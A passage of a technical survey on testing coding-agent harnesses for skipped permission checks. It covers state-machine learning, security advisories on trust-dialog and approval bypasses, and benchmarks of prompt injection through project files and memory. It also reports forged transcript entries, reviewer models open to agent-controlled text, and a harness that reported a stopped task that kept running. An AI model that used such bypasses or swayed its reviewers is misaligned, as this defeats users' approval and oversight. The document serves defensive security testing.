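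These methods mostly improve the test inputs. They could help a tester produce realistic sequences of events for a harness, but the tester still needs an oracle to recognise a skipped permission check.

### Comparing the two approaches

| Method | Faults it can reveal | Access it needs | What it means to find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Wrong responses to the order of valid messages | Messages, a mapper and a reliable reset | No fault for the chosen inputs, if the requirements cover it and the program has no more states than assumed |
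| StateInspector | The same, including some faults that take many steps to reach | The same, plus the running program's memory | The same, if the tool also identified the memory that stores the state |
| Most state-aware fuzzers | Crashes and memory errors | Usually source code and recorded sessions | No crash in the sessions tried |
| Puffin | Crashes and violations of listed security properties | Source code that the tester can modify, plus a detailed model of the protocol | No detected violation in the sessions tried |

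Fuzzers can find faults that a learner's well-formed messages would never trigger, such as a buffer that overflows when a length field is wrong. This advantage matters less for permission checks, because a lifecycle bypass needs no malformed input. Fuzzing is also easier to apply to large programs, because a tester can stop at any time and keep the bugs found so far, whereas the number of queries needed to learn a complete model rises steeply with the number of states and inputs. Black-box checking reduces the number of queries when there is a violation to find.

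Learning and fuzzing differ most when they find no faults. A finished model that meets every requirement gives a conditional guarantee, even for sequences nobody tried. A fuzzing run shows only how long the fuzzer ran and how much code it reached. Lenaerts ran Puffin for seven million sessions on MbedTLS without planted faults and reached 30.5% of the connections between blocks of code. Puffin raised three alarms, all timeouts that did not recur. Since Puffin had found most of the planted memory faults within a few thousand sessions, this is some evidence that MbedTLS has no similar faults within Puffin's reach. It is very little evidence about skipped authentication, because Puffin had already missed both of the skips that Lenaerts planted.

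## What limits the size of system that can be learned?

Learning gives a stronger guarantee than fuzzing only if the learner finishes. Kruger and colleagues note that learning a complete model of a large real-world system often takes more than a day. Six things make it hard to finish: the tests needed to confirm a model, the time each query takes, the number of inputs, the data inside those inputs, timing and concurrency, and replies that vary from run to run.

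### Tests that multiply with depth

Checking a hypothesis usually takes more work than building it. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests in the W-method. For a hypothesis with *n* states, *k* inputs and an allowance of *d* missing states, it is on the order of

*n*² · *k*^(*d* + 1)

The factor *n*² comes from reaching and then identifying each state, and the exponential part comes from the *d* + 1 arbitrary inputs between those two steps. The table applies the formula to a program with 20 states and ten inputs, ignoring constant factors.

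| Missing states allowed for | Tests | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1.1 hours |
| 1 | 40,000 | 11 hours |
| 2 | 400,000 | 4.6 days |
| 3 | 4,000,000 | 46 days |

With ten inputs, each additional step of depth multiplies the number of tests by ten. Real programs often require fewer tests than this worst case, but learning GnuTLS with twelve inputs still took 68,578 tests before de Ruiter and Poll shortened the method.

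An allowance of three missing states is also small. Vaandrager and Melse point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) that each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. One forgotten variable could therefore add 20 states to the 20-state program, for which the formula gives about 4 × 10²³ tests.

Choosing the tests more cleverly does not remove the exponential growth. For example, if a combination lock with a six-digit code gives the same reply to every digit until someone completes the code, a tester may have to try a million codes, although the lock has only about seven states. Larrauri and Bloem note that later methods mostly reduce the sequences needed to identify states, and that none improves on the W-method in the worst case.

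Vaandrager and Melse replaced the limit on the number of missing states with the assumption that every state of the program lies within *d* steps of a state that the hypothesis already reaches. They proved that the tests generated by the W-method and several related methods also give a guarantee under this assumption. A learned model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server has 55 states and 13 inputs. With *d* = 2, the old guarantee covered programs of up to 57 states, while the new one covers some with as many as 9,309. Three other well-known methods do not always give the stronger guarantee.

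The new assumption suits a fault one or two unusual events away from normal use, such as the second login in the file server example. It would not hold for the backdoor planted in OpenSSL for the StateInspector experiments, which opened only after five unexpected messages.

### Slow queries

Each test requires a reset and a wait for replies. If a program needs ten seconds per test instead of one, the 40,000 tests in the table take more than four days. Tests that get no reply are especially slow, because the tester has to wait for the full time limit before concluding that none will come.

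Maehren and colleagues used two changes to cut their local trial on OpenSSL from over six hours to under six minutes. Ending each wait as soon as a known reply arrived cut the time to 161 minutes alone, and skipping queries that could not reveal anything new cut it to just under 15 minutes alone.

In their Internet study, stored or predictable replies answered an average of 99.79% of the sequences the learner requested. This made it practical to generate 42,000 random tests for every state of every hypothesis. They chose that number after a trial on popular websites, in which 95% of the equivalence tests needed fewer random tests to find a counterexample.

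A learner can also save time by starting from a model of an earlier version of the program, which is called adaptive learning. The learner takes the sequences that reached and distinguished the old program's states and tries them on the new program. It can then rediscover many states without waiting for a counterexample. An outdated model may waste time, but it does not put false answers into the new model, because every answer still comes from the new program.

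Kruger and colleagues tried a version of this on 18 TLS models. Their learner needed only a reference, a small automaton that describes which input sequences avoid errors, rather than a full earlier model. They produced references from 10,000 random runs, by asking ChatGPT-5 to derive them from the TLS 1.2 standard, and by reading the standard themselves. Learning with a reference usually took about as many inputs as learning without one. The researchers suggest that the TLS models may have been too easy to learn, or the references too vague to help. The results are therefore weak evidence that reuse would save much time on harnesses.

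### Too few inputs, or too many

A learner tests only the inputs in its alphabet, which the tester chooses. The 2017 SSH study would have missed the libssh login bypass because its alphabet left out the input needed to trigger it. That bypass led Maehren and colleagues to include server-only messages in their TLS alphabet.

Adding inputs, however, sharply increases the number of tests. Learning queries grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but tests grow as a power of it, and the exponent rises by one for each missing state the tests allow for. When they allow for two, doubling the number of inputs multiplies the tests by eight. Some of the benchmarks that Pellen and colleagues used have up to 200 inputs, so allowing for one more missing state multiplies the tests by up to 200. They report that allowing for more than two is not feasible at that size.

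Besides adding inputs in stages, Maehren and colleagues limited the work of learning by first scanning each server for supported features, then removing the inputs for features it didn't support.

Another remedy keeps all the inputs but uses fewer of them in the middle of each test. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) illustrates this with a coffee machine whose four inputs are a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. The learner's hypothesis omits the machine's memory of a second coin. The W-method generates 112 tests when set to allow for two missing states. The tea and espresso buttons never change the state in the hypothesis, so a tester might leave them out of the middle of each test. This leaves only 12 tests, which still expose the missing state.

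A tester cannot know in advance which inputs are safe to leave out. The 2024 method therefore combines several restricted sets of tests with the full set, and draws tests more often from the sets that have already produced counterexamples. It helped little with small and medium-sized models. It helped more with larger ones, where Pellen and colleagues report that it learned complete models of 15 industrial controllers from the 2019 software-verification contest and partial models of others.

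### Using knowledge of errors

Kruger and colleagues (2026) shortened the tests for programs that return only errors after a first error, and adapted the L# algorithm to such programs. The basic version does not explore the states reached after an error. Other versions also use a reference to avoid sending sequences that should fail.

The algorithms were tested on models of controllers from ASML, which makes machines for producing computer chips. The largest model had 115 states. Within a budget of a million inputs and resets, ordinary L# found 27 of them and the basic error-aware version found 73. With a perfect reference, the learner found all 115 after an average of 8,368 inputs and resets.

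The researchers could build a perfect reference because they already had the controller's model, and they consider such references unrealistic for real controllers. For TLS, they wrote a cautious reference from the public standard. It ruled out only sequences sure to fail and always reduced the number of inputs needed.

A wrong reference can lead to a wrong model, because the learner never sends a sequence that the reference rules out. When Kruger and colleagues altered four transitions in a correct reference, 56% of the learning runs produced a wrong model. With references inferred from random runs, 87% did. The version of the algorithm that uses cautious references gave no warning in either case.

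This is a particular problem for security testing, because a skipped check shows up as a sequence that should fail but works. If a reference for the file server ruled out every read after a logout, the learner would never send the sequence that exposes the flaw. A tester looking for lifecycle bypasses therefore can't rule out a sequence just because the documentation forbids it.

A refused tool call rarely ends a harness session, so the method would also need to be extended to handle recoverable errors. Kruger and colleagues list this extension as future work.

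### Identifiers, paths and other data

Real inputs contain file paths, amounts and identifiers with endless possible values, and a mapper can send only a few of them. Suppose a server lets users read documents numbered below 100 and refuses requests for any others. If the mapper only requests document 5, the learned model will contain no refusals.

A symbolic automaton labels its transitions with conditions, such as "any number below 100", instead of single inputs. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns such conditions for machines with many possible outputs. Comparable earlier algorithms could learn only yes-or-no outputs, limited the kinds of conditions, or relied on conditions written by hand.

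The algorithm generalises from a small set of concrete values. For the document server, it might start with document 0 and, when the read succeeds, propose that every read succeeds. If document 250 is then a counterexample, the algorithm might propose that refusals start at 250. Further counterexamples lower the boundary until it reaches 100. The algorithm can then predict the reply for every document number from just two values, 0 and 100.

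Irie and colleagues show that the number of equivalence queries grows linearly with the number of states, whereas an earlier analysis of a related algorithm gave a quadratic bound. But in practice, tests have to replace these queries, and random tests might find a refused document quickly but take a long time to hit number 100 exactly.

Symbolic automata test each input separately, so they cannot express a rule that a value must match an earlier one. Register automata can, because they store values from past inputs and compare new values with them. A register automaton needs only one register to model a server that issues a session number at login and later accepts only that number. An ordinary Mealy machine would need a separate state for each possible number.

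Approvals often have the same structure. If a user approves a change to one file, the harness has to compare the path in the tool call with the path the user approved. A tester whose mapper always uses the same path cannot discover whether the approval also works for other files.

### Timing and concurrency

A Mealy machine has no clock. If an approval expires after ten minutes and the learner sends every sequence within seconds, the model will not show what happens after it expires. The tester can add a ten-minute wait as an input, but a thousand queries that each include one wait would take about a week.

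Kruger and colleagues describe two ways of adding time to a model. Wallner and colleagues start with an untimed outline, which may be incomplete or wrong, and add the timing with genetic programming, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and selects the best. Dengler and colleagues learn an ordinary Mealy machine and then add a probability distribution for each delay. Both methods still require waiting for slow events.

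When parts of a system run in parallel, their state counts multiply, so three independent parts with ten states each have 1,000 combined states. The worst-case number of learning queries grows with the square of the number of states, so learning the parts separately could take thousands of times fewer queries than learning the whole system.

Testing one part is harder when the tester can reach it only through another. Larrauri and Bloem studied pairs of machines in which the first machine's outputs are the second machine's inputs. Their method requires the tester to know how the first machine works and to observe the messages between the two. It handled combinations with up to a thousand states, whereas published experiments with earlier methods for this situation had handled fewer than ten. Applying the method to a harness would require a boundary between the permission check and the rest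 of the program where the tester can observe messages.

Concurrency also makes the order of events uncertain. If a user's approval and cancellation arrive at almost the same time, a harness may process either one first, so the same test can give different results on different runs.

### Contradictory replies

The basic algorithms need consistent replies. A learner may treat one wrong reply as evidence of a new state and keep looking for a machine that does not exist. Unpredictable replies were probably a main reason learning finished for only 22% of the TLS servers in the Internet study.

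Maehren and colleagues settled contradictions by taking the majority reply from seven runs, which works well against occasional network delays. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of giving the same wrong reply, the majority of seven runs will be wrong only about once in 370 times.

But voting can hide a real flaw. Suppose a harness skips a permission check in one run out of ten because two events sometimes arrive in a different order. The correct behaviour would win almost every vote, and the learned model would show a harness that always asks for approval. A security tester therefore has good reason to keep the rare replies and examine them separately.

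The language model is an obvious source of variation in an agent harness. A tester can replace it with a scripted stand-in, but network delays and parallel tools will still cause variation. AALpy's algorithms for non-deterministic systems would preserve the rare replies but require many more repetitions.

### How large are the models learned so far?

Vaandrager and Melse note that models of realistic protocols often have up to a few dozen states and inputs. The largest models in the Internet study had 39 states, and the 387-state model of OpenSSL's DTLS client is unusually large for a protocol. Black-box checking has found faults in a controller with 3,966 states, but it did not learn the complete model.

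The size of a program's code doesn't reliably predict the size of its learned model, because a learner distinguishes only the states that its chosen inputs can reveal. OpenSSL 1.0.2 is a large library, but the learned model of its TLS server had only seven states with seven inputs. A harness with a million lines of code could also have a small model if the inputs are a few well-chosen events.

Permission settings could still make a harness's model large. Six permission modes, a trusted or untrusted folder and the three stages of the imaginary approval gate give 36 combinations. Including whether a saved session exists doubles this to 72. If all the combinations are reachable and behave differently, checking the model with ten inputs while allowing for one missing state would take about 518,000 tests, or six days at one test per second. This rough estimate leaves out sub-agents, hooks and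 parallel tool calls. Learning a complete model therefore looks feasible for a narrow part of a harness but not for the whole program.

### Can language-model agents do the learner's job?

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can avoid some of this work by guessing a program's structure from a few examples. They call this agentic automata learning. The agents each had one tool for output queries and one for exact equivalence queries about a hidden machine that accepted or rejected strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. Each agent could make at most twice as many calls as the better of L* and TTT needed for the same machine.

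The 80 machines had two to nine states, with 20 in each of four size groups. Menaged and colleagues tested six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, and Llama 3.3 70B.

No language model solved more than 25% of the machines with eight or nine states, while the learning algorithms L* and TTT solved them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, solved 85% of the machines with four or five states. When it succeeded on the largest machines, it used about 45.8% more calls than TTT. The three models that ran without reasoning solved no machine with four or more states.

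To find out why the agents failed, the researchers ran passive learning algorithms on the answers each agent had collected. In some cases the algorithms could recover the machine, so the agent had enough information but drew the wrong conclusion. In others they could not, so the agent had asked the wrong questions. All six models made both kinds of mistake. After about 60 calls, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasted roughly a fifth of its calls on questions it could have answered from earlier replies, while L* and TTT made no such calls.

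The agents were also expensive. The 480 runs cost about $1,200 in total, and the longest took about 20 hours. A real program would be harder to learn than these machines, because it would have more than two inputs and no tool could confirm that a model of it was correct.

The results date from June 2026, and the study's project page lists no models beyond the original six. Newer models may well do better. The test also prevented the agents from writing or running code, and discarded their private reasoning between calls. An agent with ordinary programming tools could run TTT itself, and would need its own judgement mainly for building the mapper and interpreting the learned state machine.

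## Have agent harnesses skipped permission checks in practice?

Since 2025, the makers of at least six agent harnesses have fixed flaws in which the harness checked permission too late, checked something other than what it ran, or didn't check at all. The evidence comes from security advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw and list the affected and repaired versions. Advisories cover flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they don't measure how often checks fail in ordinary use.

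### The trust dialog in Claude Code

At start-up, Claude Code shows a dialog where the user chooses whether to trust the folder. Four published flaws let a project's code or settings take effect without the user's agreement.

The first, CVE-2025-59536, was a bug in the dialog itself. Tenable (2025) reports that Claude Code could run code from a project before the user had accepted the dialog. The second involved Yarn, a program that installs software packages. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code checked the user's Yarn version, and this check could run project code before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic fixed the Yarn flaw in version 1.0.39, but the dialog bug remained until version 1.0.111.

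In the third flaw, Claude Code made two decisions in the wrong order. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes how Claude Code set the permission mode from its settings files, including one supplied by the project, before deciding whether to show the dialog. A project could therefore put the session into Bypass Permissions without the user seeing the dialog. The flaw is a lifecycle bypass, even though Bypass Permissions is a legitimate mode.

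In the fourth flaw, unlike the earlier ones, the trust check ran at the right time, but it relied on a file that the project could control. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) traces the flaw to a missing check on that file's contents, which let an untrusted folder pass as one the user had already trusted. The flaw appeared in version 2.1.63, soon after Anthropic had fixed the previous one in 2.1.53, so a tester who had examined the dialog once and found it sound would have missed it.

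### Start-up checks in other products

Many agents get extra tools from MCP servers, separate programs that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A project can list the servers it uses, and starting one runs a command on the user's computer.

OpenAI's Codex CLI loaded such lists from a project without asking the user. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* gives 0.23.0 as the fixed version, but *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 0.23.0 among the affected versions.

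Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also ran commands from a project's configuration automatically. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) notes that the user first had to trust the project when prompted. Wiz, the security company that reported the flaw, objected that the assistant had not asked the user about the MCP servers themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fixed version asks about them separately. Whether the old version skipped a check depends on what a user agrees to by trusting a project.

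OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two flaws in Gemini CLI that Google fixed together. When Gemini CLI ran in headless mode, without a person at the keyboard, it trusted every folder automatically. Its most permissive approval mode also ignored the detailed part of the user's list of allowed commands, so a user who had allowed one harmless shell command had in effect allowed every shell command. Google fixed the first flaw by making headless mode follow interactive mode's trust rule. Harnesses have no common standard, but a test can sometimes use one mode of a harness as the reference for another.

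The clearest example of hidden state in these advisories is in a tool server, not a harness. The AWS API MCP Server lets an agent run commands on a user's AWS account, and the user can set a policy that forbids some of them. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), the server loaded the data for this policy at startup. If loading failed, the server kept running and skipped the policy check on every request until someone restarted it, unless the user had turned on an option to block requests in that case. The account's own access limits still applied.

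### Approvals that no longer match the action

A harness can ask for approval at the right moment and then run something else. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), once a user had approved an MCP server in the code editor Cursor, Cursor did not ask again if someone later replaced the approved command.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, had several flaws of this kind. In one, approval covered a program's name but not the file it referred to, so a different program could run if the name came to refer to another file (GitLab, 2026). In another, a script could change after the user had approved it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27022* (2026) reports that OpenClaw now compares certain kinds of script with a copy taken at approval and refuses to run any that have changed.

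A third OpenClaw flaw needed no outside change. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026), OpenClaw could approve one form of a command and then assemble a different form for execution, but only if the command started another command through a shell. OffSeq's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* lists version 2026.5.18 as the fixed version.

OpenClaw also had two routes to the function that answers approval requests. The direct route checked whether the connected program had permission to approve actions, but a chat command reached the same function without that check, according to Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*. A program without that permission could therefore approve a command that was awaiting approval.

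### Which of these flaws could a state model show?

The table sorts the flaws into two kinds. "Order" means the program acted before or without a required check, or relied on an approval that a later event should have cancelled. "Contents" means the steps came in the right order, but the result was wrong for a particular file, path or command.

| Product | Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Kind |
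|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CVE-2025-59536 | before 1.0.111 | 1.0.111 | Order |
| Claude Code | CVE-2025-65099 | before 1.0.39 | 1.0.39 | Order |
| Claude Code | CVE-2026-33068 | before 2.1.53 | 2.1.53 | Order |
| Codex CLI | CVE-2025-61260 | up to 0.23.0 (disputed) | disputed | Order |
| Gemini CLI | Automatic trust and ignored allowlist | before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 | Order |
| Amazon Q Developer's language server | CVE-2026-12957 | before 1.65.0 | 1.65.0 | Order |
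| AWS API MCP Server | CVE-2026-16584 | 0.2.13 to before 1.3.47 | 1.3.47 | Order |
| Cursor | CVE-2025-54136 | up to 1.2.4 | 1.3 | Order |
| OpenClaw | Program changed after approval | before 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.1 | Order |
| OpenClaw | Script changed after approval | up to 2026.3.7 | 2026.3.8 | Order |
| OpenClaw | Second route to the approval function | before 2026.2.2 | 2026.2.2 | Order |
| OpenClaw | Command reassembled after approval | before 2026.5.18 | 2026.5.18 | Contents |
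| Claude Code | CVE-2026-40068 | 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | 2.1.84 | Contents |
| Amazon Q Developer's language server | CVE-2026-12958 | before 1.69.0 | 1.69.0 | Contents |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | CVE-2026-29783 | up to 0.0.422 | 0.0.423 | Contents |

The last two rows are typical faults of contents. Amazon Q's language server did not check whether a link inside a trusted folder led to a file outside it. Copilot CLI has rules for recognising commands that only read data, and NVD's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* describes how certain harmful commands passed as harmless. A learner would find such a fault only if its mapper happened to send the right link or command. It would be more natural to fuzz the rule itself.

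A learned model could in principle show the eleven ordering faults. Most take only two or three events, such as an approval, a change and an execution, so the size of the model would not be the main obstacle. Choosing the inputs would be harder, because the start-up flaws appear only if the folder contains something that can take effect too early, and the approval flaws appear only if something changes outside the harness. As with the libssh bypass, a learner would miss a fault if its alphabet left out an event needed to trigger it.

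The sequences may be short partly because short ones are easier to find. None of the fifteen entries involves cancelling a tool or resuming a session. An attacker can plant a file in a shared project but can seldom make a user press "cancel" at a particular moment, so security researchers have less reason to look for bugs in those operations. Direct tests of agent frameworks, however, have measured failures of approval gates.

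None of the flaws in the table came from a wrong decision by a model-based check, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Vendors might not treat a single wrong decision as a vulnerability, since no classifier is always right. A state model would be little help with such errors, because the check did run.

### How people found the flaws

Outside researchers reported most of these flaws. Three of the four Claude Code reports came through HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, and Benjamin Faller, Michael Hess and the Swiss company Redguard reported the Yarn flaw. Researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security reported the Gemini CLI flaws through Google's bug bounty programme. Check Point found the Codex CLI flaw and, according to heise online's *MCPoison*, the one in Cursor.

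None of these advisories credits automata learning or state-aware fuzzing, but few describe a method at all. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) and *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) list how the flaw was discovered as "unknown". Codex CLI is a partial exception, since Techzine reports that Isabel Mill and Oded Vanunu of Check Point set out to test whether it handled automatically loaded project files safely. They started with a suspicion about one step, not the list of inputs that an automata learner would start with.

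### Agents compared with operating systems

Coding agents now do much of what an operating system does, such as starting and stopping programs, controlling access to files, and saving and restoring work. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) looked in current agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 11 that worked in essentially the same way and 65 with no equivalent, most of them protections. They based 84 of their verdicts on documentation and design, without an experiment or published evidence of a particular case.

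They tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2. In many runs, they replaced the language model with a script that made fixed tool calls, to show what the harness itself would block regardless of the model's choices.

When resuming a session, all three harnesses accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user. Anyone who could edit the file could insert instructions into the resumed session. Li and colleagues do not regard this as an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files. The permission mode did not carry over to the resumed session. This differs from Soldani's account of resuming Claude Code by session ID, perhaps because the experiments used only headless mode.

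The harnesses differed most in how they stopped tasks. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. The researchers noticed the surviving process because they inspected the computer instead of relying on the harness's reply. A learner that recorded only the reply would have modeled the task as stopped.

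In all 45 runs across the three harnesses and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. In Claude Code this is documented behaviour rather than a skipped check, but if a parent enters a permissive mode by mistake, its sub-agents inherit those permissions.

The study also tested the models that review actions in Claude Code and Codex CLI. When the reviewing model returned an error, an unusable answer or nothing, both harnesses blocked the action. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 of the harmless actions it was given, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. Both reviewers receive text that the agent controls, so an agent might be able to influence their decisions. Li and colleagues did not try to make either reviewer approve a harmful action, so they did not measure how often that error occurs, though it is more dangerous than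 blocking a harmless action.

Each experiment with a real model had only five runs per setting, and the researchers do not claim that any result always holds. They also did not test what happens when a person answers an approval prompt.

### Two benchmarks of complete agents

Two benchmarks from August 2026 measured how often attacks succeed against complete agents, meaning real models running in real harnesses. Both hid harmful instructions in material the agent encountered while doing an innocent task.

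In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 test cases covering six phases of a harness's work: configuration, adding extensions, routine operation, saving state, taking consequential actions and recovering from an incident. They tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot), running each case three times with simulated services. GPT-5.4 graded the results. In a sample of 360 runs, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded matched those from fixed rules 89.7% of the time.

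Attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the combination of model and harness, while the agents completed 75.0% to 97.6% of the harmless tasks. Configuration was the weakest phase in all three harnesses. Noticing an attack did not always prevent it. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 31.2%.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 328 cases in which harmful content enters something the harness keeps, such as a memory file or a reusable set of instructions, and takes effect during a later task. The benchmark records how far each attack gets, from no contact with the harmful content to a completed violation, and converts this into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means the attack stopped earlier.

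Seven harnesses, each with one model, scored between 43.3 and 62.3, although some could not run every case. Six models scored between 22.7 and 58.7 in Claude Code. The harness also mattered: GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. In a separate trial with Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs, but in no more than 2.5% when the researchers removed any one part of the attack, such as the saved content. This is good evidence that the delayed attack, not the innocent task, caused the violations.

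### Why these benchmarks cannot isolate the harness

An attack succeeds in these tests only if the model requests the harmful action and the harness carries it out. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model makes the request, and *g* the share of those requests that the harness lets through. The attack success rate is then

*a* = *r* · *g*

A rate of 20% could mean that the model always makes the request and the harness blocks it in four runs out of five. It could also mean that the model makes the request in one run out of five and the harness never blocks it. Both harnesses get the same rate, even though the second has no working check.

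Keeping the model fixed while changing the harness does not solve the problem, because the harness also affects *r* through its standing instructions, its tools and the way it labels text from outside. GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of 54.7% in OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot. In one case, it released secret credentials in OpenClaw but refused in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two harnesses presented the source and authority of the request differently. If so, some of Nanobot's advantage came from the model behaving more cautiously, not from a stricter permission check.

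One of the operating-system experiments shows how misleading the combined result can be. In scripted runs, none of the three harnesses blocked a shell command from reaching an internal network address. With a real model making the decisions, the agent reached the address in all five runs in Codex CLI, one in Gemini CLI, and none in Claude Code, because the model there never tried. An end-to-end benchmark would therefore have given Claude Code a perfect result for a check it did not make.

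The stages in *HarnessSafe* separate an attempted violation from a completed one, which helps somewhat, but they do not show whether the model or the harness stopped an attack at an earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues also ran every harness with its most permissive settings, so the approval gates were mostly disabled. On either benchmark, a harness could score well despite a lifecycle bypass if its model refused the harmful requests, or score badly despite a flawless approval gate if the gate was switched off.

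## What have systematic tests of approval, cancellation and resume found?

In 2026, researchers tested agent frameworks against written guarantees about approval, cancellation and resuming, mostly using scripts in place of a language model. They could start testing as soon as they had decided what the software should do, because they did not learn a state machine first.

Most of the results concern frameworks such as LangGraph. A fault in LangGraph matters to developers who build their own agents on it, but it is not evidence of a fault in Claude Code or Codex CLI, which don't run on such frameworks.

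### Four guarantees about stopping

Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, is the only author of both *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026) and *Resume Means Resume* (August 2026). The July study sets out four guarantees:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that the user rejects never takes effect.
3. After a resume, each action takes effect at most once.
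4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan tested these requirements directly, although black-box checking could also use requirements like them. For each one, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could break it, with ordinary functions in place of a model. Each function wrote to a log at the point where a real tool's action would become irreversible. Khan decided in advance which log entries would count as a violation, so every test had a yes-or-no result. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

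| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | An action repeats after a resume | A blocking tool acts after cancellation | A tool acts after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so do other tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
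| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no gate before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout late |

CrewAI collects a person's comments only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval results. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks with an approval gate represent four separate designs.

### What ran during the pause

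Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer's account and, at the same time, to e-mail the customer that the account is gone, and only the deletion needs approval. All five frameworks with an approval gate would hold the deletion but could send the e-mail while the user was still deciding. If the user then rejected the deletion, the customer would already have received a false message.

At each step of a workflow, LangGraph starts every branch that is ready and waits for them all to finish or pause before it begins the next step. To find out which actions the pause does not stop, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes, one randomly placed approval gate and one to three actions.

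| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on its own branch | 0 of 363 |

The pause therefore prevents LangGraph from starting another step, but it doesn't stop the other branches of the current step. Responding faster would not let the user stop them, because they finish before LangGraph returns control to the program that asks for approval. In one demonstration, a tool sent a real web request to a local server, and the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

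As the last row of the table shows, no action that a workflow placed behind the gate ran without approval. The result therefore shows only that LangGraph's pause covered less of the run than a user might expect.

The problem arises only if a model proposes several actions together, so Khan also measured how often models do this. On ten tasks written to make it possible, GPT-4o combined a risky call with a harmless one in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Khan then ran three of the tasks through LangGraph with four models. The risky action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, which were all the runs in which the model proposed such a combination. This was certain to happen because the workflow put the risky action beside the gate instead of behind it, so the count reflects how often the models proposed these combinations more than how the framework behaves.

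The results were different on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that Khan did not write. GPT-4o and Claude proposed 71 batches that contained a risky call, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. Nine of the batches, all from GPT-4o, contained two or more risky calls. But when Khan chose tasks that needed two risky actions, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, GPT-4o proposed both in the same batch in all 500 runs. The kind of task seems to affect how models batch risky calls more than any general caution does, although newer models may behave differently.

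### After a cancellation or a timeout

Whether a cancelled tool stopped depended on how its developer had written it. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK could stop an asynchronous tool, which regularly returns control to the main program, but not a tool that was blocking a separate thread. In that case, the framework reported the cancellation and the tool's action took effect afterwards. The other two Python frameworks had the same fault with blocking tools. In LangGraph.js, even an asynchronous tool carried on, because JavaScript cannot interrupt such an operation once it has begun.

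The background task that survived in Claude Code, described in the previous section, is a similar failure.

The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. The OpenAI SDK does not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI waits for the late tool to finish before reporting the timeout. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one with standard Python functions. The two violations in these frameworks therefore concern a common way of using them, not a built-in feature.

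Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so long workflows can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed work. It let one branch act while another waited for approval, but *Stop Means Stop* does not count this as a broken guarantee because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that a wait in one branch pauses the others. Temporal stopped a cancelled tool only if the tool regularly reported back to the server, as the documentation explains.

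### Six properties of a resume

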